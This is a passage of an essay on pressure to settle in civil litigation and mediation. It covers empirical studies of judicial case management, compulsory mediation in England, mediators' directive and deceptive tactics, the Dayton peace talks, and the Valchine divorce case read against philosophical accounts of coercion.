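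One way to reduce the pressure is to have different judges handle settlement and trial. English courts do this in early neutral evaluation, in which a judge gives the parties a non-binding opinion on their case. Mondaq's *Early Neutral Evaluation* explains that the judge then has no further involvement, so a party who rejects the opinion will not face the same judge at trial. English judges are also wary of penalties when an evaluation fails. Solicitors Journal's *3173 Bidco v Roberts* reports that in September 2026 a judge declined to make defendants pay for an evaluation that had collapsed after they raised a new argument. He thought that routine penalties would discourage parties from trying evaluation, and that a court could seldom be sure what would otherwise have happened.

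### Whether it saves time or money

In an early experiment in New Jersey, compulsory pretrial conferences did not increase the share of cases that settled. Around 1960, the legal scholar Maurice Rosenberg compared about 3,000 injury cases, some of which a court had assigned at random to a conference. The conferences improved preparation for trial, but they took up judges' time without reducing the number of trials.

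American courts nevertheless came to rely on active management. The Civil Justice Reform Act of 1990 required every federal district to adopt a plan to reduce cost and delay. Kipp and Lewis, in *Legislatively Directed Judicial Activism*, explain that Congress wanted judges to get involved earlier and more actively, as many had already begun to do. RAND, a research institute, evaluated the results in 1996, using more than 10,000 cases from 20 districts.

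RAND found that early management by a judge shortened cases by about one and a half to two months but added about 20 hours of lawyers' work for each party. Lawyers had to prepare for conferences and answer the judge's questions, even in cases that would have settled anyway. At $200 an hour, the two sides in the wrist case would spend an extra $8,000 between them to finish a couple of months sooner.

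The best results came from combining early management with an early trial date and a shorter discovery period. RAND estimated that this would shorten cases by about 30 per cent without adding to lawyers' hours, because the shorter discovery period saved as much work as the management created. These measures give lawyers deadlines without requiring a judge to say what a claim is worth. RAND also studied mediation and neutral evaluation programmes in six districts and found no strong evidence that they changed costs, delay or lawyers' views of fairness.

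Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer (2026), in *Managerial Courts*, argue that case management by judges will often produce more accurate and efficient results than leaving the parties to fight unaided, and that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, may forbid some forms of management and require others. A judge who tells a tenant without a lawyer to bring her rent receipts is managing the case, but makes it easier for her to go to trial. So evidence in favor of active judges does not necessarily support settlement pressure.

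### Compulsory mediation in England

English courts have increasingly pressed parties to try mediation. Hazel Genn and colleagues studied two schemes at the Central London County Court in *Twisting Arms* (2007). In one, which began in 2004, the court picked cases at random and referred them to mediation, though a party could object and ask a judge for an exemption. At least one side objected in about 80 per cent of the 1,232 cases, and only 172 cases (14 per cent) reached mediation. The settlement rate among mediated cases was 55 per cent when neither side had objected and 48 per cent when the parties had objected but attended anyway.

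The small difference suggests that reluctant people can still reach agreements, although those who gave way may have been less opposed than those who never came. Parties estimated that an unsuccessful mediation added between £1,000 and £2,000 to their costs. In the second, voluntary scheme, the settlement rate fell from 62 per cent in 1998 to below 40 per cent in some later years, and Genn suspected that some parties were attending mainly to avoid a costs penalty. She concluded that encouragement, with selective pressure, would probably work better than compelling everyone.

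In *Halsey v Milton Keynes General NHS Trust* (2004), the Court of Appeal said that forcing unwilling parties to mediate would obstruct their right to go to court. This remained the usual view until *Churchill v Merthyr Tydfil* in 2023. Mr Churchill sued a Welsh council because Japanese knotweed, an invasive plant, had spread from its land to his garden. The council wanted him to use its complaints procedure first. The Court of Appeal did not make him do so, but it held that the remarks in *Halsey* were not binding. It also held that a court can order parties to try to settle, as long as the order is proportionate and leaves them able to get a judgment afterwards.

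Judges soon used this power. Mondaq's *How To Prepare For Mediation As Counsel* describes a trademark case between DKH Retail, which owns the clothing brand Superdry, and Manchester City's parent company. The parent company objected that the dispute needed a judge's ruling, but the judge sent both sides to mediation. They settled within weeks, so the court never gave that ruling. One settlement is little proof that ordering mediation works, since most commercial cases settle anyway.

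The largest use of compulsion is in small claims. Since May 2024, people in most disputes over a specified sum of up to £10,000 have had to attend a free one-hour telephone appointment with a court mediator before they can have a hearing. The mediator speaks to each side separately. Legal Futures' *MoJ rules out any exemptions to small claims mediation plan* reported that the government refused to exempt any group, but that mediators would not judge how hard people tried. Someone who answers the telephone and refuses every offer has met the obligation. A judge can make someone who doesn't attend pay costs, or can reject their case.

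The justice minister Sarah Sackman (2026) gave Parliament the most recent official figures. Between August 2024 and August 2025 the courts referred 81,206 claims, of which 56,268 reached mediation and 19,536 settled. Wolters Kluwer's *A nudge to mediate* gives figures for 2021, when the parties could still refuse mediation.

| | Mediations | Settlements | Settlement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties could refuse (2021) | 20,831 | about 11,500 | 55% |
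| Compulsory (August 2024 to August 2025) | 56,268 | 19,536 | 35% |

The rate fell, as expected when people who would have refused must take part, but the number of settlements rose by about 8,000. The courts held some 35,000 more mediations, or more than four for each extra settlement. This could still be worthwhile, because an hour on the telephone costs much less than a hearing. The comparison is rough, since the number of claims also changed between the two periods and some of the extra settlements would have happened anyway.

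Before the scheme began, officials estimated that it would reduce hearings by 15 to 55 per cent and free 1,400 to 5,200 days of judges' time a year. Settlements amount to 24 per cent of claims referred, so the saving is probably towards the lower end of that range. The median small claim took 39 weeks to reach trial in the summer of 2025, nearly six weeks less than a year earlier, according to Parallel Parliament's *Civil Proceedings*. Mediation may have contributed, but other changes in the courts could also explain the fall.

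Some of the lawyers who doubted the scheme now view it more favourably. Fuller, Allchorne and colleagues (2026), in *Compulsory small claims mediation update*, write that the early sceptics were perhaps too cautious. Fuller and colleagues work for a law firm, though, and at least 59 per cent of civil cases in the county courts had an unrepresented party in the summer of 2025, according to Meagher in *The Vanishing Court*.

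Being forced to attend may be less dangerous for these people than not knowing what a judge would award. If a builder owes a customer £2,000 and offers £700 over the telephone, the customer can refuse and wait for her hearing, but she may accept if she wrongly thinks she would lose. The government promised a formal evaluation for the summer of 2026, to help it decide whether to extend compulsory mediation to other claims.

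## How mediators press for agreement, from civil courts to the Dayton talks

Judge Weinstein could refuse to postpone a trial and leave both sides unsure how he would rule. An ordinary mediator can do neither, and the mediation ends if one party walks out. Mediators who want an agreement therefore rely on directive tactics, which push the parties towards settling or towards particular terms. These range from asking a claimant how she would prove a doubtful point to threatening her. The most forceful kind, nicknamed "muscle mediation", depends on strong pressure, threats or inducements.

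In 1985, the diplomacy scholars Saadia Touval and William Zartman distinguished mediators who carry messages or suggest terms from "manipulators", who use their own resources to change what each side can gain or lose. Court mediators rarely have such resources, so they mostly try to change what the parties believe.

In the early 1980s Susan Silbey and Sally Merry watched more than 40 mediators in 175 sessions across three American programmes, which handled neighbourhood quarrels, small claims and conflicts between parents and teenagers. They found that those in all three programmes had to settle cases but could not impose a decision, and that the mediators dealt with this dilemma in similar ways. A federal court in New York later included their 1986 article in *Mediation Manipulation* (EDNY ADR Department, 2019), a set of readings on mediators' ethics.

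### Creating doubt about going to court

The mildest directive tactic is reality testing, in which the mediator asks a party to think about what would happen without a settlement. Mediation Magazine's *Best Practice for Mediators* notes that parties often arrive convinced that a judge or jury will agree with them. When both sides are so confident that no figure is acceptable to both, good questions can bring their estimates closer together and create a settlement range.

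The mediator may also bring evidence. *Civil Case Mediations* (Wall and Chan-Serafin, 2009) describes a case in which a head-on collision had severely injured a man and his child. The mediator expected a high demand and looked up awards in similar cases beforehand. When the father asked for $600,000, the mediator told him that the recorded awards were much lower. The father could at least have asked to see the records, which would have been easier to check than a mediator's general impression of his chances.

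Alfini (1997), in *Evaluative Versus Facilitative Mediation*, records a panel of Florida mediators and law professors who discussed how far mediators may go in advising the parties. In one hypothetical, a tenant had withheld rent because of an unsafe condition, and neither side had a lawyer. The mediator told them that the judge was unsympathetic to landlords. Florida's rules let a mediator point out possible outcomes but not give an opinion on how the court would decide. Lela Love, who ran a mediation clinic, thought that telling the landlord he would lose broke the rules and compromised the mediator's neutrality. Lawrence Watson, a prominent civil mediator, agreed that a mediator should not predict who would win, but he thought a mediator could still describe the cost of a trial, and even the judge's record with landlords, as facts about going to court. A landlord without a lawyer would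 probably conclude from that record that he would lose, just as he would if the mediator had predicted it.

Another panellist, Cheryl McDonald, said that a comment that was only a nudge in a joint session became more like a push in private. Nobody from the other side is there to disagree, and the mediator can give each party a different estimate. Suppose the worker in the wrist case has a 60 per cent chance of winning, but the mediator tells her it is 45 and tells the insurer it is 75. If both believe this, the least she would accept falls from $37,500 to $22,500, and the most the insurer would pay rises from $80,000 to $95,000. This makes a deal easier to reach, but it can harm either side even though the mediator has pressed both equally hard. The worker would be worse off with a settlement of $30,000 than with a trial, as would the insurer with one of $90,000.

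Wall and Chan-Serafin found that mediators pressed claimants harder than defendants. In their view, claimants usually concede more, so mediators come to expect it and push them further. Jeri Kagel, a trial consultant who commented on the study, suggested that claimants also have more room to move, because they can open with any demand they like while defendants effectively start from zero.

Silbey and Merry noticed that people familiar with the courts were more likely to ignore a mediator's warnings about court. Such warnings therefore work best on people who cannot tell whether they are true.

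### Controlling what each side hears

A mediator who moves between two rooms also decides what to pass on, which can be useful. If the insurer's lawyer calls the worker a liar and adds that he might pay $50,000, she is more likely to consider the offer if she hears only the second part. Silbey and Merry saw mediators bring people closer by slightly rewording what the other side had said or leaving some of it out. In one case, a family accused a neighbour of throwing eggs at their house, and the neighbour denied it. After two hours, the neighbour signed a statement expressing regret for the egging without admitting responsibility, and promised to avoid such actions in future.

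James Coben, a law professor and mediator, called manipulation "mediation's dirty little secret" in an article in the same readings. He described mediators who exaggerate progress early in the day to keep people talking, then warn of deadlock when a deal is close to get the last concession. He also cited two deceptions from a book-length article on mediators' techniques. In one, the mediator passes on a demand the other side never made, so that dropping it later will look like a concession. In the other, the mediator doesn't deliver a party's proposal but lets that party think the other side has received it.

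The parties can seldom discover such a trick because they would have to compare what the mediator told each of them. By 2000, Florida barred mediators from knowingly misrepresenting material facts, and Minnesota barred false statements of fact or law. Coben doubted that rules could catch most manipulation, which is subtler than a lie. He thought people might protect themselves better by expecting it, but someone attending her first mediation is unlikely to expect it.

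Some of the misleading statements that Silbey and Merry heard concerned the agreement itself. Mediators in the courthouse-based programme sometimes said, falsely, that a clerk or judge would file it. In interviews afterwards, nearly a third of people in each programme thought their agreement was legally binding or were unsure, though none of the agreements was binding.

### Long sessions and deadlines

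Time puts pressure on people even if the mediator says nothing. After five hours a party may be tired and hungry, and may not want to have wasted the day. At a training event in Minnesota, a high percentage of the mediators told Coben that encouraging parties to skip lunch was a good way to keep the pressure on.

A gentle style can have the same effect. Silbey and Merry contrasted a bargaining style, in which mediators look for each side's lowest acceptable offer, with a therapeutic style, in which they encourage people to talk about their feelings. Therapeutic sessions often lasted more than four hours, and the researchers sensed that the sessions wore people down. In one case a man had sued his estranged wife for $750 towards debts from their marriage. She had left him because he drank and was violent. The mediator spent more than an hour asking her about the marriage, although she doubted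 its relevance, and then another hour with the husband. When the couple returned to the bills, they still could not agree who owed them, and settled on small monthly payments from the wife. She left angry and did not make all the payments.

A party that concedes early risks giving away more than it needed to, so both sides have a reason to wait. A deadline forces them to choose between the current offer and no agreement.

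In 1990 William Ross, Donald Conlon and Allan Lind reported an experiment on how deadlines combine with a mediator's manner. They had 57 pairs of women negotiate over who should pay $6,000 of costs after an actor withdrew from a television play. Each woman started with $6,000. An equal split would leave her with $3,000, and failure to agree would leave her with $750. Some pairs knew exactly when time would run out. Some had a warm mediator, and others had a businesslike one who concentrated on the task.

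| | Settled with a warm mediator | Settled with a businesslike mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Known deadline | 92.8% | 60.0% |
| Unknown deadline | 80.0% | 84.6% |

With so few pairs, the difference under a known deadline could be due to chance. But pairs who settled with a businesslike mediator also took longer when they knew the deadline, and they rated the result less fair although the amounts were no different. Ross and his colleagues suggested that the negotiators resented a mediator who pushed them when they already knew how long they had. The negotiators played for cash prizes of a few dollars, so the experiment cannot show how people would behave with their home or health at stake.

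### How a mediator's proposal works

Suppose the worker has come down to $70,000, the insurer has gone up to $45,000, and neither will move again. She would accept $55,000, but if she said so, the insurer would treat that as her new demand and bargain down from there. The insurer would pay $60,000 but keeps that to itself for the same reason. They could therefore fail to reach a deal, even though any figure between $55,000 and $60,000 would benefit both.

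A mediator's proposal removes this difficulty. The mediator writes down terms, say $57,000, and gives them to both sides, who cannot negotiate over them. Each side privately tells the mediator yes or no by a deadline. If both accept, the case settles. Otherwise the mediator announces only that there is no agreement and does not reveal either answer.

| Worker's answer | Insurer's answer | Result | What the worker learns | What the insurer learns |
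|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Settlement at $57,000 | The insurer accepted | The worker accepted |
| Yes | No | No agreement | The insurer refused | Nothing about her answer |
| No | Yes | No agreement | Nothing about its answer | The worker refused |
| No | No | No agreement | Nothing about its answer | Nothing about her answer |

If the worker says yes and the insurer says no, the insurer cannot tell whether she would have accepted $57,000, so she can go back to demanding $70,000. She gives up nothing by saying yes unless the insurer also accepts, so she no longer has to worry about conceding first.

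The answers may not stay secret, because the mediator knows both. In an example from Kluwer Mediation Blog's *Mediators Proposals A Story* (2014), the mediator gave each of two businessmen a figure to mark Y or N, and one accepted while the other refused. The mediator then spoke privately to one of them, who said he needed only a small change to satisfy his board, and took the revised figure to the other. This may have rescued a useful deal, but a negotiator who expects a second round has a reason to refuse the first proposal, hoping that the other side has accepted and will give a little more.

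The proposal also gives the mediator a lot of power over the price. On the original estimates, $45,000 and $70,000 are both within the settlement range, so both parties could accept either figure if they would rather settle than risk losing the deal. After her lawyer's fee, the worker would keep $30,000 of the lower figure or about $46,700 of the higher one. A mediator who cares most about agreement will look for the figure least likely to be refused, which may not be the fairest.

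The mediator's number can also act as an anchor, a figure that influences people's later estimates. In an experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people what share of United Nations members were African. The median guess was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65, although the number was plainly arbitrary. A figure from an experienced mediator who has read the file should have more influence than one from a wheel. Spangler (2013) argues that courts should use more mediation partly because anchoring and overconfidence distort ordinary settlement talks. However, a mediator can correct a misleading opening demand only by giving the parties other figures, which also become anchors.

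Lawyers try to influence the figure a mediator proposes. They may ask what figure she has in mind or tell her what their client would accept, according to Quinn's *Mediator's proposals* (2014). An insurer's lawyer who has seen dozens of proposals is probably better at this than someone attending a first mediation. Quinn thinks the mediator must choose the number herself, but also that the growing use of proposals reduces the parties' autonomy.

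Defenders of mediators' proposals reply that anyone can refuse one. As safeguards, Bloomberg Government's *A Mediator's Private Whisper Can Break a Million-Dollar Deadlock* says the mediator should wait until both sides have stopped changing their offers and have agreed to receive a proposal. But a client may find it hard to judge a number that comes without reasons. Daily Journal's *Your case, your call* imagines a client who asks her lawyer, "Is that really the best we can do?" The lawyer does not know, having had no chance to question the mediator's thinking or test the other side. A short deadline makes the number even harder to judge. Advocate Magazine's *Mediator settlement proposals* warns that parties with too much time may overthink a proposal and regret it before accepting, but some of them may have realised that the offer was poor.

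### Blame and threats

A mediator can also make refusal feel shameful. In Silbey and Merry's study, mediators asked people who resisted why they had come to mediation and whether it wasn't better to talk problems out. Such questions turn a disagreement about money into one about whether the person is reasonable. The person can still walk out, but many people would rather concede something than seem difficult.

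Silbey and Merry classed mediators' warnings about court as manipulation rather than threats, even when mediators suggested that someone was bound to lose or might go to jail, because the mediators did not control what the court would do. The distinction is less clear to the parties. One mediator told the researchers that if someone in a small claims case refused to settle, he would say he was giving the case back to the judge, who would allow only 30 days to pay. A party could easily take this to mean that the mediator and judge were working together. If the mediator could actually influence the judge, as the custody mediators whom Grillo criticised could, the warning would be a threat in the full sense.

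### Does pressure produce the settlements?

In 1987 Florida gave its judges the power to send any case to mediation. *Trashing, Bashing, and Hashing It Out* (Alfini, 1991) describes three styles among the mediators who took on this work. "Trashers" tore apart each side's case, usually in private, until both were ready to consider more modest figures. "Bashers", many of them retired judges, spent little time on the merits and pressed the parties to move from their opening offers until they met somewhere in between. Those who preferred "hashing it out" let the parties talk directly and intervened more when talks stalled. A basher could therefore settle a case without learning much about who was right, and the result would depend heavily on which side had opened with the more extreme figure.

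It is harder to show that these methods cause agreement. In Wall and Chan-Serafin's study, observers followed 29 lawyers and judges through 62 civil mediations. More than half the cases settled, but the researchers found no detectable effect of the mediators' behaviour on whether a case settled. In 17 cases the parties moved quickly to a deal whatever the mediator did, and in 10 the talks stalled at once, for instance because the claimant refused to concede anything. In the other 35, the mediator's techniques affected how people behaved, though the mediator was often reacting to them. Settlement rates differed greatly by type of case, at 69 per cent for motor claims and only 10 per cent for contract disputes.

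A larger 2011 study by Wall, Timothy Dunne and Chan-Serafin was more favourable to pressure. They observed 100 civil mediations and found, to their surprise, that assertive mediators could obtain settlements without greatly reducing the parties' satisfaction. In a follow-up, *Friendly Persuasion in Civil Case Mediations* (2014), Wall and Chan-Serafin read the transcripts of 50 cases in which assertive mediators had reached agreement. These mediators first established their authority, then alternated between pressing the parties and simply carrying offers. They moved the parties in small steps and lowered their hopes along the way, so that someone who had given up on $70,000 might be pleased with $50,000.

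This explains how a mediator can press people without angering them. But the follow-up covered only cases that ended in agreement, so it left out parties who resented the pressure enough to leave. As in Albuquerque, a satisfied claimant also may not know that she could have got more.

Research on labour disputes is also mixed. Posthuma, Dworkin and Swift (2002), in *Mediator Tactics and Sources of Conflict*, surveyed 149 union and management representatives. The pressure they reported from mediators did not correlate significantly with successful settlement, while friendliness and calming people down had clear positive correlations. Pressure seemed to help somewhat when inflexible parties were the obstacle. The measure of success included whether the parties felt the agreement was their own, so an agreement reached under heavy pressure might have scored poorly even though everyone signed.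 Galin (2014), in *What makes court-referred mediation effective?*, observed 103 cases in Israeli labour courts and found more agreements where soft tactics outnumbered pressure tactics by a wider margin.

None of these researchers assigned mediators to press in some real cases and hold back in others. Mediators may save their hardest tactics for cases that are going badly, which would make pressure look less effective than it is. The evidence still does not justify pressing a reluctant party on the ground that the case would otherwise not settle, because many cases settle without pressure.

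### Dayton as the case for pressure

The best argument for heavy pressure comes from the Bosnian war, which killed about 100,000 people between 1992 and 1995 as repeated attempts at mediation failed. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered some 8,000 Bosniak (Bosnian Muslim) men and boys from Srebrenica. NATO aircraft bombed the Bosnian Serbs in August and September, while Croatian and Bosnian government troops reduced Bosnian Serb territory from about 70 per cent of the country to around half. A ceasefire followed in October.

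On 1 November the American diplomat Richard Holbrooke brought the presidents of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base near Dayton, Ohio. The delegations lived in neighbouring barracks, and the Americans kept journalists away so that nobody could perform for the public at home. Holbrooke could also offer or withhold things the parties wanted. Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, wanted an end to the sanctions that had crippled his country's economy. The Bosnian government wanted military aid and a strong NATO force to keep the peace.

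After nearly three weeks the talks stalled over the town of Brčko, which both the Bosnian government and the Serbs claimed. The Americans told the delegations that they would close the conference the next morning and circulated a draft announcement of its failure. That morning Milošević offered to leave Brčko to arbitration. Bosnia's president, Alija Izetbegović, accepted the agreement, calling it perhaps unjust but more just than continuing the war. Bosnia stayed a single state, with 51 per cent of its land under a Bosniak-Croat federation and 49 per cent under a Serb republic that included Srebrenica. NATO sent about 60,000 troops, and the war did not resume.

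Delay at Dayton could have led to thousands of deaths, mostly among people who had no part in the talks. The worker's claim carries no comparable risk, and she can ask a judge to decide if mediation fails, whereas no court could have settled the Bosnian war. Holbrooke's pressure also worked differently. A mediator who tells the worker that she may lose doesn't change her chances in court, but bombing and sanctions changed what the leaders actually faced if they refused to settle.

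Even so, pressure at the conference was only part of the reason for peace. Before the talks began, the fighting had already brought the division of land close to its final form, and a ceasefire was in force. The agreement also harmed people whom nobody at Dayton represented. Its constitution reserved the three seats of the presidency for a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this discriminated against a Jewish citizen and a Roma citizen who could not stand for the presidency, and Bosnia had still not corrected it fifteen years later.

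### Whether agreements made under pressure last

Bosnia may be an unusual success. In *Making and Keeping Peace*, Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen (2005) studied ceasefires in wars between states after 1945 and found that those made under outside pressure were more likely to collapse. They argued that a ceasefire lasts while its terms roughly match what each side could expect from more fighting. Outside pressure can stop a war on terms that don't match those expectations.

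Suppose a government could win 60 per cent of some disputed land by fighting on, but would consider its losses in the fighting as bad as losing 5 per cent of the land. It should then refuse any settlement that gives it less than 55 per cent. An outside power gets it to accept 50 per cent by promising aid that the government values as much as another 10 per cent. If the aid stops and the military balance is unchanged, the government has a reason to go back to war.

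In *Agreement without Peace?* (2008), Kyle Beardsley reached a similar conclusion about international crises. He found that mediation made renewed conflict less likely at first but more likely in the long run, and he thought the danger was greatest when mediators used their own leverage. In an earlier study, he and three colleagues had compared styles of mediation and found that manipulation was the most effective way to get a formal agreement, while helping the parties communicate did more to reduce tension permanently.

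These results could exaggerate the harm that pressure does. Outsiders may press hardest in conflicts that were likely to restart anyway, and statistical corrections for this are imperfect. Wars between states are also rare, and a few rivalries, such as the Arab-Israeli one, account for many of the ceasefires. But the explanation fits Bosnia, because outside pressure did not end with the signing. Foreign troops were still there thirty years later, under European Union command, and an international official had wide powers to impose laws and dismiss politicians.

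A civil settlement does not need this kind of support, because a court will enforce it. Once the worker signs a release, she cannot sue again, whereas a government that regrets a peace agreement can go back to war. A settlement that a tired claimant accepted for far too little money will therefore usually last as well as a fair one.

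## When persuasion becomes coercion in the Valchine divorce mediation

A party can ask a court to cancel a mediated settlement, but regret is not a sufficient reason. In 1999, Kalliope Vitakis-Valchine asked a Florida court to cancel her divorce settlement about a month after she signed it, arguing that her husband David, his lawyer and the mediator had coerced her. Judge Stevenson's opinion deciding her appeal, *Vitakis-Valchine v. Valchine* (2001), describes what she said the mediator told her in private.

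### The mediation and the wife's allegations

The couple had been married for nearly twelve years, and their divorce case had lasted at least eighteen months when the court ordered them to mediate. Each had a lawyer, and the wife's brother came with her. After a short joint meeting, the mediator dealt with the two sides in separate rooms. Seven or eight hours later they had a 23-page agreement covering alimony, bank accounts, retirement savings and the husband's federal pensions. The wife wanted to keep the embryos the couple had frozen during fertility treatment, but under the agreement she "reluctantly agreed to provide them to the husband to dispose of".

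She testified that the mediator told her the judge would never give her the embryos and would order their destruction. He also said that if she had a child from them after the divorce, her husband would not have to pay child support. At one point he threw the papers on the table, said he gave up, and warned her that he would tell the judge it was her fault if there was no agreement. He assured her that she could sign that day and still object to any of the terms at the final hearing.

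The wife testified that the mediator told her she had no right to her husband's pensions, that they were worth only about $200 a month, and that fighting for them in court would cost at least $70,000. At $200 a month, it would take more than 29 years to cover that cost, even if she received the entire pensions. But she said neither she nor the mediator knew what the pensions were worth. She later listed the couple's assets with a new lawyer and calculated that she had received about $34,000 too little, not counting the pensions. Even if she were certain to win that $34,000, she would lose $36,000 by going to court if a trial cost $70,000. If it cost $15,000, a figure that came up at the hearing, she would gain $19,000. She said she would have gone to trial at $15,000.

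The mediator repeatedly mentioned that his daughter was leaving for law school. While someone typed the final draft, the wife heard him on the telephone asking for a strong drink to be ready for him. He then told everyone they had five minutes to finish and get out. She said she signed because she believed what he had told her and felt she had no alternative.

The appeal court did not decide whether any of this was true. The mediator testified before she did, so he did not directly answer her allegations. The court official who first heard her challenge had not ruled on them either, because no Florida decision then allowed a court to cancel a settlement over a mediator's misconduct.

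### Why a mediator's misconduct can undo a settlement

Under Florida's ordinary contract law, the wife would have lost even if all her allegations were true. People can usually escape a contract if the other party forced them into it, but not if the pressure came from a third person. This rule protects the other party, who may have done nothing wrong. The evidence supported the finding that neither the husband nor his lawyer had coerced the wife or known of any misconduct by the mediator.

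The appeal court made an exception because a judge had ordered the mediation. It held that a court-appointed mediator is in effect an agent of the court and "no ordinary third party". A court should not enforce an agreement its own agent obtained by coercion or other improper tactics, even if the husband was innocent. The appeal court sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the mediator had substantially broken Florida's rules for mediators, and whether that had led to the settlement.

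The wife still lost because, as Tetunic (2018) reports in *The Irony of Mediator as Problem Maker*, the trial court found no misconduct that justified overturning the agreement. A disciplinary panel reprimanded the mediator in 2006 for giving his opinion on how the court would decide the case. It also expressed concern about the session's length and lack of breaks. The two decisions are compatible because a mediator can break a rule without causing the settlement. In 2008 a court enforced the term that required the wife to give her husband the embryos.

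Tetunic counts more than 140 citations of the decision by courts, lawyers and scholars, but parties who complain about mediators rarely succeed. When courts do cancel an agreement, they tend to rely on other law. In a Tennessee case, a friend of the father posed as a court-connected mediator, persuaded the mother to dismiss her lawyer and told her she could not get more than $8,750 in unpaid child support. The court cancelled the agreement for fraud, and an appeal court upheld this in 2009, finding that the father had known of at least some of the lies.

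In a 2013 Florida case, a woman said the mediator had not let her take the agreement home for the weekend. A trial judge cancelled the agreement, but an appeal court reinstated it, partly because she had had a capable lawyer. A claimant who complained in 2002 that a mediator had misstated the value of his case lost for a similar reason. The court held that he could not rely on a prediction his lawyer could have checked.

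The *Valchine* rule covers only court-ordered mediation. Someone who chose to mediate and faced the same pressure from the same mediator would have to rely on ordinary contract law.

### Threats, deception and the rightful baseline

Even if all the wife's allegations were true, some would not amount to coercion. Persuasion gives someone honest reasons to accept a settlement. Deception gives them false beliefs about their choices, while manipulation exploits states such as tiredness or shame. A threat changes what will happen to them if they refuse.

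Philosophers usually identify a threat by comparing the consequences of refusing a proposal with a baseline. In his essay *Coercion* (1969), Robert Nozick used the normal and expected course of events as that baseline, so a proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of refusing worse than they would normally have been. A robber who demands your wallet at gunpoint is threatening you because you would otherwise have walked home unharmed, whereas a shopkeeper who won't hand over a coat until you pay leaves you no worse off than you would normally be.

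"Expected" can mean what would probably happen or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave whose owner beats him every day and now offers to skip tomorrow's beating if he does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the slave is entitled to. Nozick thought it should count as a threat because the slave would prefer the treatment that morality requires. In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer made rights central to the test. In his account, a proposal coerces someone if refusing it would leave her worse off than she has a right to be and she has no reasonable alternative to giving in.

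| Alleged tactic | Closest category | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Saying the judge would order the embryos destroyed | Persuasion, if honest and well founded | It was deception if he did not believe it |
| Saying she had no right to the pensions and would spend $70,000 fighting for them | Deception, if he knew he had no basis for it | It was an error if he believed it, and persuasion if it was also well founded |
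| Saying she could sign and object later | Deception | It was a mistake if he believed it |
| Throwing down the papers and giving up | Manipulation | He may really have meant to end the session |
| Saying he would blame her to the judge | Threat | It was closer to a warning if the court required such a report |
| Giving everyone five minutes to finish | Unclear | She may have been able to continue another day |

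The alleged threat to tell the judge she was to blame is the clearest case of coercion. It meant that if she refused to settle, she risked going to trial before a judge who thought she had been unreasonable, rather than one who knew only that the talks had failed. Wertheimer's test also requires that she had no reasonable alternative, which is less clear because her lawyer was beside her and could have objected to such a report.

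The alleged assurance that she could object later shows a limit of the test, because it made signing look almost free of risk without making refusal any worse. She could therefore have given up the embryos without feeling threatened. A statement like this can undermine consent as thoroughly as a threat, even if the mediator believes it. The alleged statements could also have reinforced each other, because someone with five minutes left has no time to check a figure for legal costs or the value of a pension.

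The five-minute deadline is hard to classify because it is unclear what the wife was entitled to. A mediator may go home at the end of a long day, and if she could have come back the next week, he was only ending the session. But if she reasonably believed that she had to sign or lose the deal, and she was entitled to enough time to decide, the mediator was making refusal worse for her than it should have been.

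Much of the wider argument about settlement also depends on the choice of baseline. In the wrist case, an insurer's offer of $25,000 does not coerce a worker who is behind with her rent, because she can still refuse it and sue. The offer may exploit her, but it takes nothing away. Someone who thinks she has a right to a prompt and affordable trial could reply that she is already below her rightful baseline, but if slow courts put her there, the insurer may not be responsible.

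### What the rules require

Florida's rules for mediators prohibit more than coercion, so a mediator can break them by lying, without threatening anyone. The rules that the appeal court applied in *Valchine* barred mediators from misrepresenting important facts, predicting the ruling or improperly influencing a party. They also made the mediator responsible for helping people reach "informed and voluntary decisions".

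National guidance also relies on party self-determination, the principle that the parties decide freely and with adequate information. Standard I of the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) calls for "free and informed choices as to process and outcome". The word "process" matters in a case like *Valchine* because it implies that a party may ask for a break or a second session as well as reject the terms.

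The Florida Supreme Court amended its rules in *In re Amendments to the Florida Rules for Certified and Court-Appointed Mediators* (2024), effective January 2025. The rules now say a mediator must not "unduly" influence a party, instead of "improperly", a change the court did not explain. A more useful amendment limits what mediators may report to the judge. They may report an agreement, a partial agreement, no agreement or a further session, but not whether anyone negotiated in good faith. Anything more needs the parties' written consent. A mediator who threatened to tell the judge that one side was to blame would now be threatening to break this rule, but this would not reassure a party who didn't know about it.

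Mediators still may not predict the ruling, so a mediator could tell a wife that a judge might refuse her the embryos, but not that the judge would never let her have them. The ban prevents false certainty, but it can also deprive someone without a lawyer of a useful estimate.

The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025) are stricter about pressure. Under them, a mediator "shall never pressure parties into settlement" and should offer them time to reflect before they sign. The standards have the force of law only if a court or regulator adopts them. The American Bar Association's House of Delegates was due to consider them in February 2026, but the association's *2026 Midyear Meeting Daily Journal* (2026) lists no vote on them.

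The 2005 standards are also under review, and Best (2026), in *Thoughts on 2005 Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, urges the reviewing committee to ban using time and fatigue as pressure. Best, a mediator, writes that some colleagues deliberately stretch sessions into the evening, when people are ready to sign anything, and that mediators discuss this openly at conferences. A full-day fee also gives mediators a reason not to finish by lunchtime. This is one practitioner's account and cannot show how common the practice is.

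Lawyers who mediate have a further duty not to mislead. The New York State Bar Association's *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* argues that they must not exaggerate the way advocates can when negotiating, because people expect an honest assessment from someone neutral.

Even a clear rule may not help someone who has already signed a settlement. Exon and Watts (2026), in *Mediation Standards of Conduct*, note that in many states a breach of the mediation code gives no one a right to sue. California goes further and bars anyone from using its rules for court-connected civil mediation to challenge a mediated settlement. In *Valchine*, by contrast, the Florida court held that a substantial breach of the mediation rules could be a reason to cancel a settlement.

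### Self-determination as the freedom to say no

Welsh argued in 2001 that such rules would do little, because the meaning of self-determination had become much narrower. Early supporters had wanted the parties to devise their own solutions and choose the standards for judging whether a result was fair. In court-connected mediation, lawyers and mediators had come to do most of this work, and the parties kept little except the final decision. They had become more like consumers, choosing from terms that other people had prepared. Aggressive mediators put even their freedom to refuse those terms at risk.

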